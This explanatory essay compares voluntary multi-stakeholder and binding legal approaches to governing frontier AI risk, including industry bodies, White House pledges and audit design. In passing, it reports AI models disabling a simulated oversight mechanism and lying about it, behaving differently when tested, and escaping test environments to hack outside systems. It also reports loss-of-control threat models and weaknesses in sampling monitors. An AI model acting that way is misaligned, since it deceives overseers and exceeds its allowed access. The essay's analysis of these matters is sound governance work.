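# Multi-stakeholder versus binding legal approaches to governing future AI risks

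## What the two approaches are and how to compare them

In multi-stakeholder governance of artificial intelligence, companies, governments, researchers and civil society (such as charities, campaign groups and professional bodies) work out rules together, usually without the power to enforce them. Binding law imposes duties on companies or states through statutes, regulations or treaties. Both approaches now apply to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Most efforts to manage the risks of these models are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the companies' own practices into legal requirements.

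### The risks in question

"Future AI risks" is shorthand for severe harms that increasingly capable models could cause: loss of control, catastrophic misuse and large accidents.

Experts disagree most about loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, define it as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this is implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. It would require a system able to undermine human oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the chance, such as one with access to cloud computers or payment systems. In one laboratory study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made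 false statements about what they had done. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control, partly because they could not work alone for long enough. Newer models have since surpassed those systems.

Catastrophic misuse means that someone deliberately uses a model to cause mass harm, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks.

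In a large accident nobody intends the harm. A small number of models underpin applications in hospitals, banks and schools, so one fault can cause failures in all of them at once. (The EU AI Act's term "systemic risk" means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues use the same phrase for the effects of widespread use, such as lost jobs.)

### Why such risks are hard to govern

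The worst of these harms have never happened, so there is no accident record to learn from. Evidence about them comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for proof. Testing can supply only some of the missing evidence. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected until after release.

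Few organisations can build a frontier model, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers in the United States and China produced almost nine in ten of the notable models of 2024. This concentration should make governance easier, since there are few parties to negotiate with or monitor. But those developers also hold most of the knowledge about their models, including what data they used, what went wrong in training and how the models performed in internal tests. Outsiders cannot afford to repeat the work, so under either approach someone has to obtain that information from the companies.

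The companies' incentives are also a problem. Much of the harm would fall on strangers, so a developer has less reason to prevent it. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. These incentives are probably the best reason to prefer law, which can hold all the rivals in a market to the same duty.

Speed, however, favors voluntary agreements. Models improve from month to month, while major laws take years to make. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, describes how the popularity of generative AI in late 2022 largely surprised European policymakers who had been working on AI for years, and who then had to adapt their approach quickly. Laws can also go out of date. Some apply only to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), but developers have since found ways to increase capability by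 using more computing power when a model answers a question, which a count of training operations doesn't include. A voluntary text is easier to revise, but that also makes it easier to weaken.

A model built in one country can do harm in another, and a company can move abroad to avoid strict rules. International agreement would help with both problems, but negotiations would be slow, and countries would give up some sovereignty and have less room to try different rules.

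### Multi-stakeholder governance and its neighbours

AI policy borrowed the multi-stakeholder model from the internet, which no single government or company runs. The non-profit corporation ICANN coordinates domain names, an open standards body of engineers writes many of the technical protocols, and private companies operate most of the networks. In 2005 the Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG), set up by the UN Secretary-General, defined internet governance as the making and applying of shared principles, rules and procedures "by Governments, the private sector and civil society, in their respective roles". The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, adopted in December 2025, keeps that definition and calls for the full involvement of international organisations and the technical and academic communities as well. In it, the Assembly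 also welcomed a Global Dialogue on AI Governance among governments "and all relevant stakeholders".

The phrase "in their respective roles" leaves open the hardest question, which is who decides. Some people take it to mean that all the groups are equals, and others that governments decide after hearing everyone else. Taking part also does not guarantee influence. Global Partners Digital (2025), an advocacy organisation, reported that developing countries complained during the UN talks that governments and industry in the Global North increasingly shape decisions affecting them. *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* argues that "multi-stakeholder" is too crude a label, because it has been used for processes that are neither open nor participatory, and some critics have then dismissed all multi-stakeholder processes as captured.

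The analogy with the internet also has a weakness. A network operator that ignores the common protocols cuts itself off from everyone else, so following them is in its own interest. But an AI developer may gain by skipping a costly safety test, so the success of internet standards is weak evidence that voluntary AI safety rules will hold.

The loosest academic definition of a multi-stakeholder process requires only two kinds of participant, so a pledge between companies and a government would qualify. The UN's list of participants is much longer. Taggart and Abraham, who study how the idea spread, describe it as a norm that everyone who affects a global problem or is affected by it should help to address it. A pledge signed only by companies and a government is narrower than that, because it leaves out the researchers who could test its claims and the public who would suffer if it failed.

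Three related terms need defining separately. Under self-regulation, companies write their own rules and check their own compliance. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required the company to make, and it may come out of self-regulation, a deal with a government or a broader process. Co-regulation mixes the two forms: law sets the duty and a negotiated code sets out how to meet it, as the EU now does for the most capable general-purpose models. Binding law was rare for a long time. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) lists twenty examples of AI governance initiatives, of which only three come under laws and binding regulations.

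### Obligation, precision and delegation

Sorting rules into binding and voluntary hides a good deal. A finer scheme comes from international relations, where Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, a group that included the political scientist Duncan Snidal, separated three properties of a rule:

- Obligation: whether the rule legally binds those it covers, so that others can judge their conduct by the procedures of law.
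- Precision: whether the rule states unambiguously what conduct it requires, permits or forbids.
- Delegation: whether third parties, such as a court or an agency, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

Each is a matter of degree, and each can vary without the others.

A rule's precision is separate from its legal force. For example, a legislature that wanted to stop AI models from helping novices make biological weapons might enact that "developers shall take appropriate measures to prevent their models from contributing to biological weapons". Every developer would be legally bound, but none could tell from the text whether it had complied. If no such law existed, a company might instead publish a promise to have each model tested before release. An outside laboratory would give 50 volunteers with no training in biology a series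 of harmless laboratory tasks to do with the model's help, and another 50 the same tasks with only a search engine. If the first group completed over a tenth more of the tasks, the company would withhold the model. Anyone who saw the results could tell whether the company had kept its promise, but no law would have required the promise, and the company could drop it the next year.

Vagueness matters less when a law delegates the power to interpret it. If the statute also created an agency with power to say what "appropriate measures" are, and courts to hear appeals, each decision would make the duty more specific. The early competition rules of the European Economic Community developed this way. The treaty articles were mostly imprecise, and the European courts and institutions built a detailed body of law on them. Abbott and colleagues regard imprecise rules with strong delegation as a common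 and effective response to uncertainty, which makes the combination attractive for AI, where nobody yet knows the right test. Without the agency and the courts, each developer would more or less decide for itself what "appropriate" meant. Csernatoni has a similar worry about the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty with vague obligations and no robust enforcement mechanism.

Most of the possible combinations of these properties occur in real agreements. The ratings below come from Abbott and colleagues, who simplify each property to high or low.

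| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| European Economic Community competition rules | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
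| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |

To protect the ozone layer, states first accepted a binding treaty made up mostly of general statements and exhortations, and two years later they added a protocol with detailed rules. A vague text can therefore be a first step, although Abbott and colleagues also point to regimes that stayed at the same level for decades or slid back.

Some lawyers hold a traditional view that a rule either binds or does not, which makes "soft law" a contradiction in terms. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, treat hard and soft law as alternatives, complements and sometimes antagonists, and all three relations occur in AI governance.

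The scheme deliberately excludes how strict a rule is, since a non-binding declaration and a treaty can have identical content. It also excludes compliance, because including it in the definition would make it impossible to ask whether legal rules increase compliance. Abbott and colleagues do not hold that more law is always better, and think softer arrangements may suit parties with diverse interests.

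### Enforceability and accountability

Critics of voluntary arrangements often say they lack "teeth", a word that conflates enforceability with accountability. An arrangement is enforceable if someone has the power to compel compliance or punish a breach. An actor is accountable if it must explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences.

A legal duty can be enforceable without anyone holding the developer to account. For example, a law might fine any developer that files its annual safety report late. A computer could issue the fine and the developer could pay it without any official reading the report or asking what caused the delay.

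A developer can be held accountable for a commitment that is not legally enforceable. For example, a developer might break a voluntary promise to let outsiders test its models. No court could order it to keep the promise, and no regulator could fine it. But a parliamentary committee could summon the chief executive, question her in public and publish a damning report, after which several ministries might stop buying the company's products. This may well hurt the developer more than a fine for late filing, but it depends on the committee caring about the issue and on customers having other suppliers.

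### Four questions for every case

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five American AI proposals on four questions, which are why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. Those questions suit plans that have not yet been put into effect. Arrangements already in operation also have authors, inspectors and sometimes breaches, which four slightly different questions can identify.

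1. Who writes the terms? Obligation, precision and delegation do not cover this at all, and it is where multi-stakeholder governance makes its main claim. Companies know the technology best and also have the most to gain from lenient terms. It matters who had a vote, who was merely consulted and who was absent.

2. How is risk defined? This is mostly a matter of precision. A definition may name a kind of harm, a capability, a quantity of computing power or a risk threshold, meaning a stated level of risk or capability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Whether vague thresholds let companies carry on building more capable models regardless is one of the main disputes in the field.

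3. Who checks? It may be the company itself, an auditor it pays, a public agency, or no one. Outside monitoring is expensive and can slow useful work without delivering the protection it promised, as Schiff points out, and a company's own staff may know better where to look. They also work for the company.

4. What follows a breach? The answer may be a fine, an order to withdraw a model, expulsion from a club, bad publicity or nothing. A penalty in a statute counts for little if the agency has no staff to pursue it, so the answer has to cover what has happened in practice as well as what the text allows.

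## The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

Large AI companies founded two non-profit organisations to work out good practice together. The Partnership on AI, founded in 2016, splits its board evenly between companies and non-profit organisations, which makes it a fully multi-stakeholder body. The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, admits only companies that develop or deploy frontier models and is therefore closer to self-regulation. Both rely on persuasion, so their value depends on whether they change how companies behave.

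### The Partnership's board and its money

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft formed the Partnership on AI in autumn 2016, and Apple joined as another founder a few months later (Xconomy, *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*, 2017). Universities, charities and human rights groups joined later. By 2024 the Partnership had 126 member organisations in 16 countries.

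The board approves the overall research plan and decides who may join. The bylaws, as summarised on the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page, require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations. The first board had six of each, with Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind taking turns in one seat. In December 2025 the directors included staff of Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Ford Foundation and the Brookings Institution.

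The six founding companies paid for the Partnership's early work with multi-year grants. Companies still contribute every year, alongside philanthropic funders such as Humanity AI, which gave $500,000 in May 2026 (Partnership on AI, 2026). The Partnership treats its main corporate income as general support, so a company cannot pay for a particular project, and the Partnership's directors may not decide what a project concludes. These rules make it hard to pay for a particular conclusion, but they do less to stop funders from influencing which questions the staff study, because directors from the companies still help approve the research plan and a dissatisfied company could stop paying.

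### The 2023 guidance

The Partnership's main work on frontier models shows how it develops recommendations. A steering committee on AI safety began discussions in 2022. The Partnership and IBM held a workshop in April 2023, and over the summer the staff and a working group drafted a text with input from people at more than 40 institutions. The Partnership published it for public comment that October, a week before the first international AI safety summit. Of the working group's 15 members, eight worked for AI companies, five for research or policy institutes and two for the Partnership itself. Companies had a narrow majority in the group, despite the even split on the board.

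*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) contains 22 guidelines for developers of foundation models, which are roughly the same as general-purpose models. A developer places its model in one of three capability tiers and picks one of four types of release, from closed development to open download. The combination determines which guidelines apply. All 22 apply to a frontier model that the public can reach only through the company's own servers. They include disclosing the planned tests before development starts, giving outside researchers access before release, and reporting safety incidents afterwards. The Partnership also advises developers to release frontier models in stages and restrict access until they have demonstrated adequate safeguards.

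Each guideline has "baseline" practices, the suggested minimum, and most also have "recommended" practices that go further. Some baselines are precise enough to check, such as the one that developers should pay the people who label their data more than the local living wage. The definition of the top tier is much looser. It covers frontier models, which significantly advance on the current state of the art, and developers decide whether their own models qualify. The online version of *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* lists GPT-4, Claude and ChatGPT as examples of the middle tier, though they were among the most capable systems of 2023. A company could therefore release one of the best models available without reaching the tier with the strictest advice. However, the Partnership does tell developers to choose the higher tier when in doubt.

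At the launch, the Partnership on AI (2023) described the guidelines as "for voluntary action", and a company can follow some and ignore others without telling anyone. In the terms of Abbott and colleagues, obligation and delegation are both low. The Partnership never offered the guidance as a substitute for regulation. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, who sat on the steering committee, endorsed the guidance while calling for new rules on the documented harms of automated systems.

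In 2023 the Partnership also planned yearly public reporting on how developers applied the guidance. A Partnership study of 13 developers, described in AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), found that several leading organisations were working out what information to share about their models' effects, while the rest were slow to share it. The public had learned more about how people use the models, but still could not tell how common harms and serious incidents were, more than two years after the guidance asked developers to report incidents. The Partnership has since announced an annual progress report and a public tracker, saying that commitments need "evidence that they're being kept". The report and tracker give outsiders a way to hold companies to account, but only with information that the companies agree to release.

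Advice that companies ignore may still affect them through legislation. The Partnership helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and in *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* it offered its guidance as a template for European rules.

### Why Access Now resigned

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", as it wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*. It added that ethical principles were only a first step and needed to be backed by binding safeguards. Access Now resigned about a year later, in October 2020. In its letter to the Partnership's leaders, it wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" there, and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult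 civil society systematically. Members also disagreed so widely that the resulting publications were of little use to Access Now. It wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would not support one.

The Partnership's members were divided over facial recognition. Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of the technology, while the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported bans, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*. The Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it.

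The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. Lyons told VentureBeat that it decided case by case where a public position would do the most good. As examples of progress, Lyons cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes, and work on fairness and transparency that had influenced how some companies handled those issues internally. But entering a contest requires little of a large company, and Lyons declined to name the participants in the fairness work, so nobody outside could check the more important example.

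Access Now's complaint was partly a disagreement about policy, and the group would probably have been unhappy with any body that declined to back a ban. The Partnership could take a firm position when its members allowed it, as when it opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial. But an organisation that seeks agreement among its members will rarely condemn something that several of them sell, even if no funder makes a threat. A proposal to stop training more capable models would meet the same obstacle.

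Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft scientist who helped to found the Partnership, defends it in the MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI*, arguing that consulting civil society early can catch problems such as stereotyping before developers build them into a system. That is a reasonable case for asking outsiders' advice, but companies can still reject that advice.

### The Forum's members

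Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023 and promised to share good practice with each other, lawmakers and researchers, as The Star reported in *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum had announced no further members by September 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which are among the 13 developers in the Partnership's study, are not members.

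To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company can be somewhat behind the leader and still join. According to the Forum's *Membership* criteria, applicants must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risk, support outside research, and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. They must have safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", but they don't have to show that a review has ever delayed a deployment.

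The Frontier Model Forum's member companies supply its directors and funding. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one director from each of the six companies, mostly heads of policy, and revenue of $2 million for 2024 and $3 million for 2025. When the companies founded the Forum, they said in *Our purpose* that within months they would set up an outside advisory board of people with diverse backgrounds. The 2024 version of the Forum's *Our mission* page still included this plan, but by September 2026 the page described only an executive director and a board of member companies. The Forum does invite outside biosafety experts to regular working groups, where they can advise but have no vote on its strategy.

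### Common tests and a channel between rivals

The Forum concentrates on severe harms from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks. Much of its output is papers on how to test for dangerous capabilities and where to set risk thresholds. In a May 2025 paper on biology, it described an emerging consensus among companies on a core threshold, the point at which a model's biological abilities "may require" further assessment or stronger safeguards. It has also proposed that companies publish some results of biological tests, share others only with trusted experts, and keep the rest private.

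Shared methods are useful because a result means little if every developer runs a different test. The Forum helps pay for new methods through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool from its four founding members and several philanthropists. One grant went to the research group SecureBio for the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on solving practical problems in virus research, many with photographs or microscope images. Companies, regulators and academics can all use the test. The Fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025.

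In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. If engineers at one company discover a prompt that gets past their model's safeguards and draws out instructions for growing a dangerous virus, the same prompt may work on a rival's model. The engineers can confidentially warn the other members, who can then test their own models and block the attack before it becomes widely known. Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, and they also have trade secrets to protect. The Forum's staff therefore spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing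 Agreement*.

Sharing is voluntary. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of attacks on safeguards and improved safety procedures, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum gave no figures and has not published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how often a company held something back. The Forum's founding mandate called for a channel that also included governments and other interested groups, but the agreement covers only members. The Forum plans to try extending the agreement to other frontier developers first.

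Information sharing is probably the best argument for an industry body. A company that warns its rivals about an attack gives up very little and can expect warnings in return. These incentives are more like those behind internet standards than those for running a costly safety test. Companies have less incentive to share information about capabilities of concern, since telling competitors what a new model can do may give away a commercial lead.

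In 2026 the Forum extended its work to newer problems. Its *Publications* list for that year includes papers on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning, security for AI agents, managing advanced cyber risks, and agents that use biological software. In a May paper, the Forum distinguished informal sharing from incident reporting, which involves a formal notification. It also testified to a US House subcommittee in June.

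### Who sets the agenda

The charge that funders set the agenda applies differently to the two bodies. It is true of the Forum, whose members fund it and make up its board. The Forum's narrow focus suits the most severe risks but leaves out most current harms to workers and the public, which the Partnership's guidance covers. The Forum's defenders can fairly reply that its members know most about how frontier models fail, and that a small group will share sensitive findings more readily than a large one.

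The evidence on the Partnership is mixed. In 2020 Lyons acknowledged that it had done no research on how AI helps technology companies concentrate power. A congressional committee had just published a long report on that subject, criticising four companies that were all founders of the Partnership. However, the Partnership's 2026 study criticised slow disclosure across a group of developers that included five of its founders. Nobody has shown that a funder blocked a project, and the gaps in its research could also come from a small staff choosing topics on which members might agree.

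Frontier Model Forum members scored higher than other companies on keeping their 2023 pledges to the White House. But the Forum admits only companies that already have safety procedures, so its members may have been more careful before they joined.

### What happens to an unsafe member

Neither body's published rules give it the power to fine members, inspect their models or stop a release. Both set conditions for joining, but neither describes a procedure for suspending or expelling a company that later behaves unsafely. The Forum's announcements since 2023 do not mention any suspensions or expulsions. The best-known member to leave the Partnership on principle was a critic.

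Expelling a company from the Forum might make the public less safe, because the company could go on selling its models but would no longer receive warnings about attacks on them. It would also have less contact with the people trying to change its behaviour. These are good reasons to keep a careless company in a body that shares information, but also reasons not to expect that body to discipline it.

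Three of the Forum's founders seem to have accepted that something more is needed. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulatory body for US brokers. The new authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They had not yet explained how the authority would enforce its standards.

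Control of an industry body would also matter more if the body had real power. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails, but objected to dominant companies writing them. A person who had worked with the Forum raised a different doubt in 李's Chinese article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another organisation, whether or not it solves the problem.

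## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

The White House has twice persuaded leading AI companies to sign safety pledges, first under President Joe Biden in 2023 and again under President Donald Trump in 2026. Both pledges are voluntary, and neither sets a penalty for breaking it. Companies may still take a promise to a government more seriously than one to an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, because a government buys their products, can investigate them and may one day regulate them. Researchers later scored the companies on the first pledge, and the results are some of the best evidence on what such promises achieve.

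### Eight commitments and three rounds of signatures

The 2023 pledge concerned generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list its eight commitments, of which the first two concern product safety, the next two security and the last four public trust:

1. Have staff and outsiders try to provoke dangerous behaviour from models (red-teaming), covering risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and harm to society.
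2. Share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, for example by paying rewards.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images.
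6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and how the company tested their safety.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens to understand and benefit from the technology.

Seven companies signed the White House pledges in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after it launched its Apple Intelligence product.

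The July version of the pledge applied only to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2 among the examples of that frontier. A company whose best model was far behind GPT-4 could therefore release a better one that still fell short of GPT-4 without the pledge applying to the new model. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the most advanced one "produced by the company making the commitment", so the pledge would cover that release.

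The new wording closed a large gap for companies behind the leaders but left a smaller one, because the commitments still did not apply to a model slightly weaker than a company's own best, such as a cheaper version for a wider public. Neither version specified how to measure whether one model was "overall more powerful" than another.

The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

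### How well companies kept the 2023 pledge

Many of the commitments were too vague to check as written. In the seventh, for example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" without specifying what would count as empowering them. Wang and colleagues therefore broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the pledge. The four indicators for the seventh commitment are whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, takes steps to advance privacy and takes steps to protect children.

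They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence on each indicator. They read the companies' main documents, such as blog posts, research papers and safety policies, and used an automated search to find more, checking the results by hand. A company scored one on an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Press reports and leaks did not count.

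The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, and earlier signatories, who had had more time, tended to score higher than later ones. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company scored 100%, so companies could have published full evidence for most of what they had promised.

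The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access to the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, scored zero on all three.

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the others without publishing evidence and still score badly. It may also have good reasons not to disclose more. Details of how it protects its model weights could help someone steal them, and it may not be free to reveal what it has told a government or a rival in confidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that companies could disclose more than they do without harming their security or their business.

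The scores may also be too generous, because a company's own account of its conduct was enough to earn a one. By the end of 2024, the public could confirm about half of what the average company had promised, but could not tell how much of that the company would have done without the pledge. OpenAI, for instance, had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before it signed.

Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledge, because nobody had set up a way to monitor it or to tell the public how it was going. They make three recommendations for future commitments:

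- Make them precise. Each commitment should name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.
- Target them. The 2023 pledge asked the same things of companies in very different businesses, including some that largely do not develop models and so have few weights to protect. Commitments should fit a particular company or a particular layer of the supply chain.
- Let the public verify them. Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing on what they had done about each commitment, and on what they would not have done otherwise.

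A voluntary pledge can meet these demands. Wang and colleagues found that the White House had already followed some of them in 2024, in a separate set of commitments on image-based sexual abuse.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

The Trump administration also preferred cooperation to regulation. In June 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to qualify. The developer of a qualifying model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out treating the scheme as authority for compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

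By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects these disclosures with the accord's wording on hacking. Several developers, most prominently Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were also calling for slower development of frontier models.

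On 29 September Trump met the companies' leaders at the White House and published a short document with their signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump signed too. Amazon and Microsoft, which were in the first group in 2023, did not sign.

The document has two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The first is slightly misleading. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that here it means AI in general. Trump prefers the term, and on the same day ordered federal agencies to adopt it.

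webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend) during training and deployment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It also ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
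2. An internal team. Staff with enough authority check that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. A board committee. An independent committee of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external checkers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

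Most large companies already oversee their finances in a similar way, with managers, internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee of the board. The arrangement makes staff warnings harder for executives to ignore, because staff can also take them to a committee of directors. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

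The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and promised to carry out the controls whether or not a law required them.

The accord itself contained no dates. The six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December 2026 with the administration's AI task force, whose chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (The list of companies had SpaceX in place of xAI. Musk runs both.) Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the deadlines:

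| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt internal standards that set a minimum for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

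The last item is weaker than the others because the companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

### An auditor without a rulebook

An outside audit is the accord's most important addition to the 2023 pledge, but the text does not define what makes an auditor independent. The company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and agrees on what the auditor will examine. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

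Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Her firm sells AI assessments and would probably gain from rules that favoured accredited firms, but her examples are persuasive. An evaluator might accept a narrow assignment, find nothing wrong and issue a favourable report that customers take as approval of the whole system. Or the evaluator might have helped to design the controls it is assessing. Two companies could both keep the promise to hire an independent auditor but get audits of very different quality.

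Desai's remedies come mostly from financial and cybersecurity auditing. Assessors would need minimum qualifications. They would disclose their business ties to the developer before starting, work to defined criteria and submit to quality review by someone else. Their reports would state what they had left out. She also points out that AI audits require both knowledge of how models behave under attack and experience in judging a company's controls and evidence, and that few people have both. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could help by certifying auditors, but the companies hope to launch it in early 2027, after the deadline for hiring an auditor.

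The phrase "operating as intended" poses a further difficulty because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer builds a monitoring program that reads one in every hundred actions its AI agents take and alerts staff if it finds an attempt to break into another organisation's computers. If an auditor confirms that the program reads that share of actions and that the alerts reach the right people, the auditor can truthfully report that the control is operating as intended, even though it would miss most break-ins. An auditor could catch this flaw only by judging the control against an outside standard, and the standards due in January 2027 are internal.

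Each company must hire an auditor by the end of December, but Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company could hire an auditor on time, release several new models over the following year and still have no audit report on any of them.

The accord also gives nobody the power to stop a release. The internal team and the board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, but the accord sets no deadline and does not require the company to hold a model back in the meantime. If an auditor found a serious flaw, the developer would decide whether to test further, repair it or restrict the release. Directors can usually halt a product under ordinary company law, so a determined committee may be able to do more than the accord requires. But a shareholder who controls most of the votes can usually replace the directors. The government has no veto either, because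 the scheme in the June order is voluntary.

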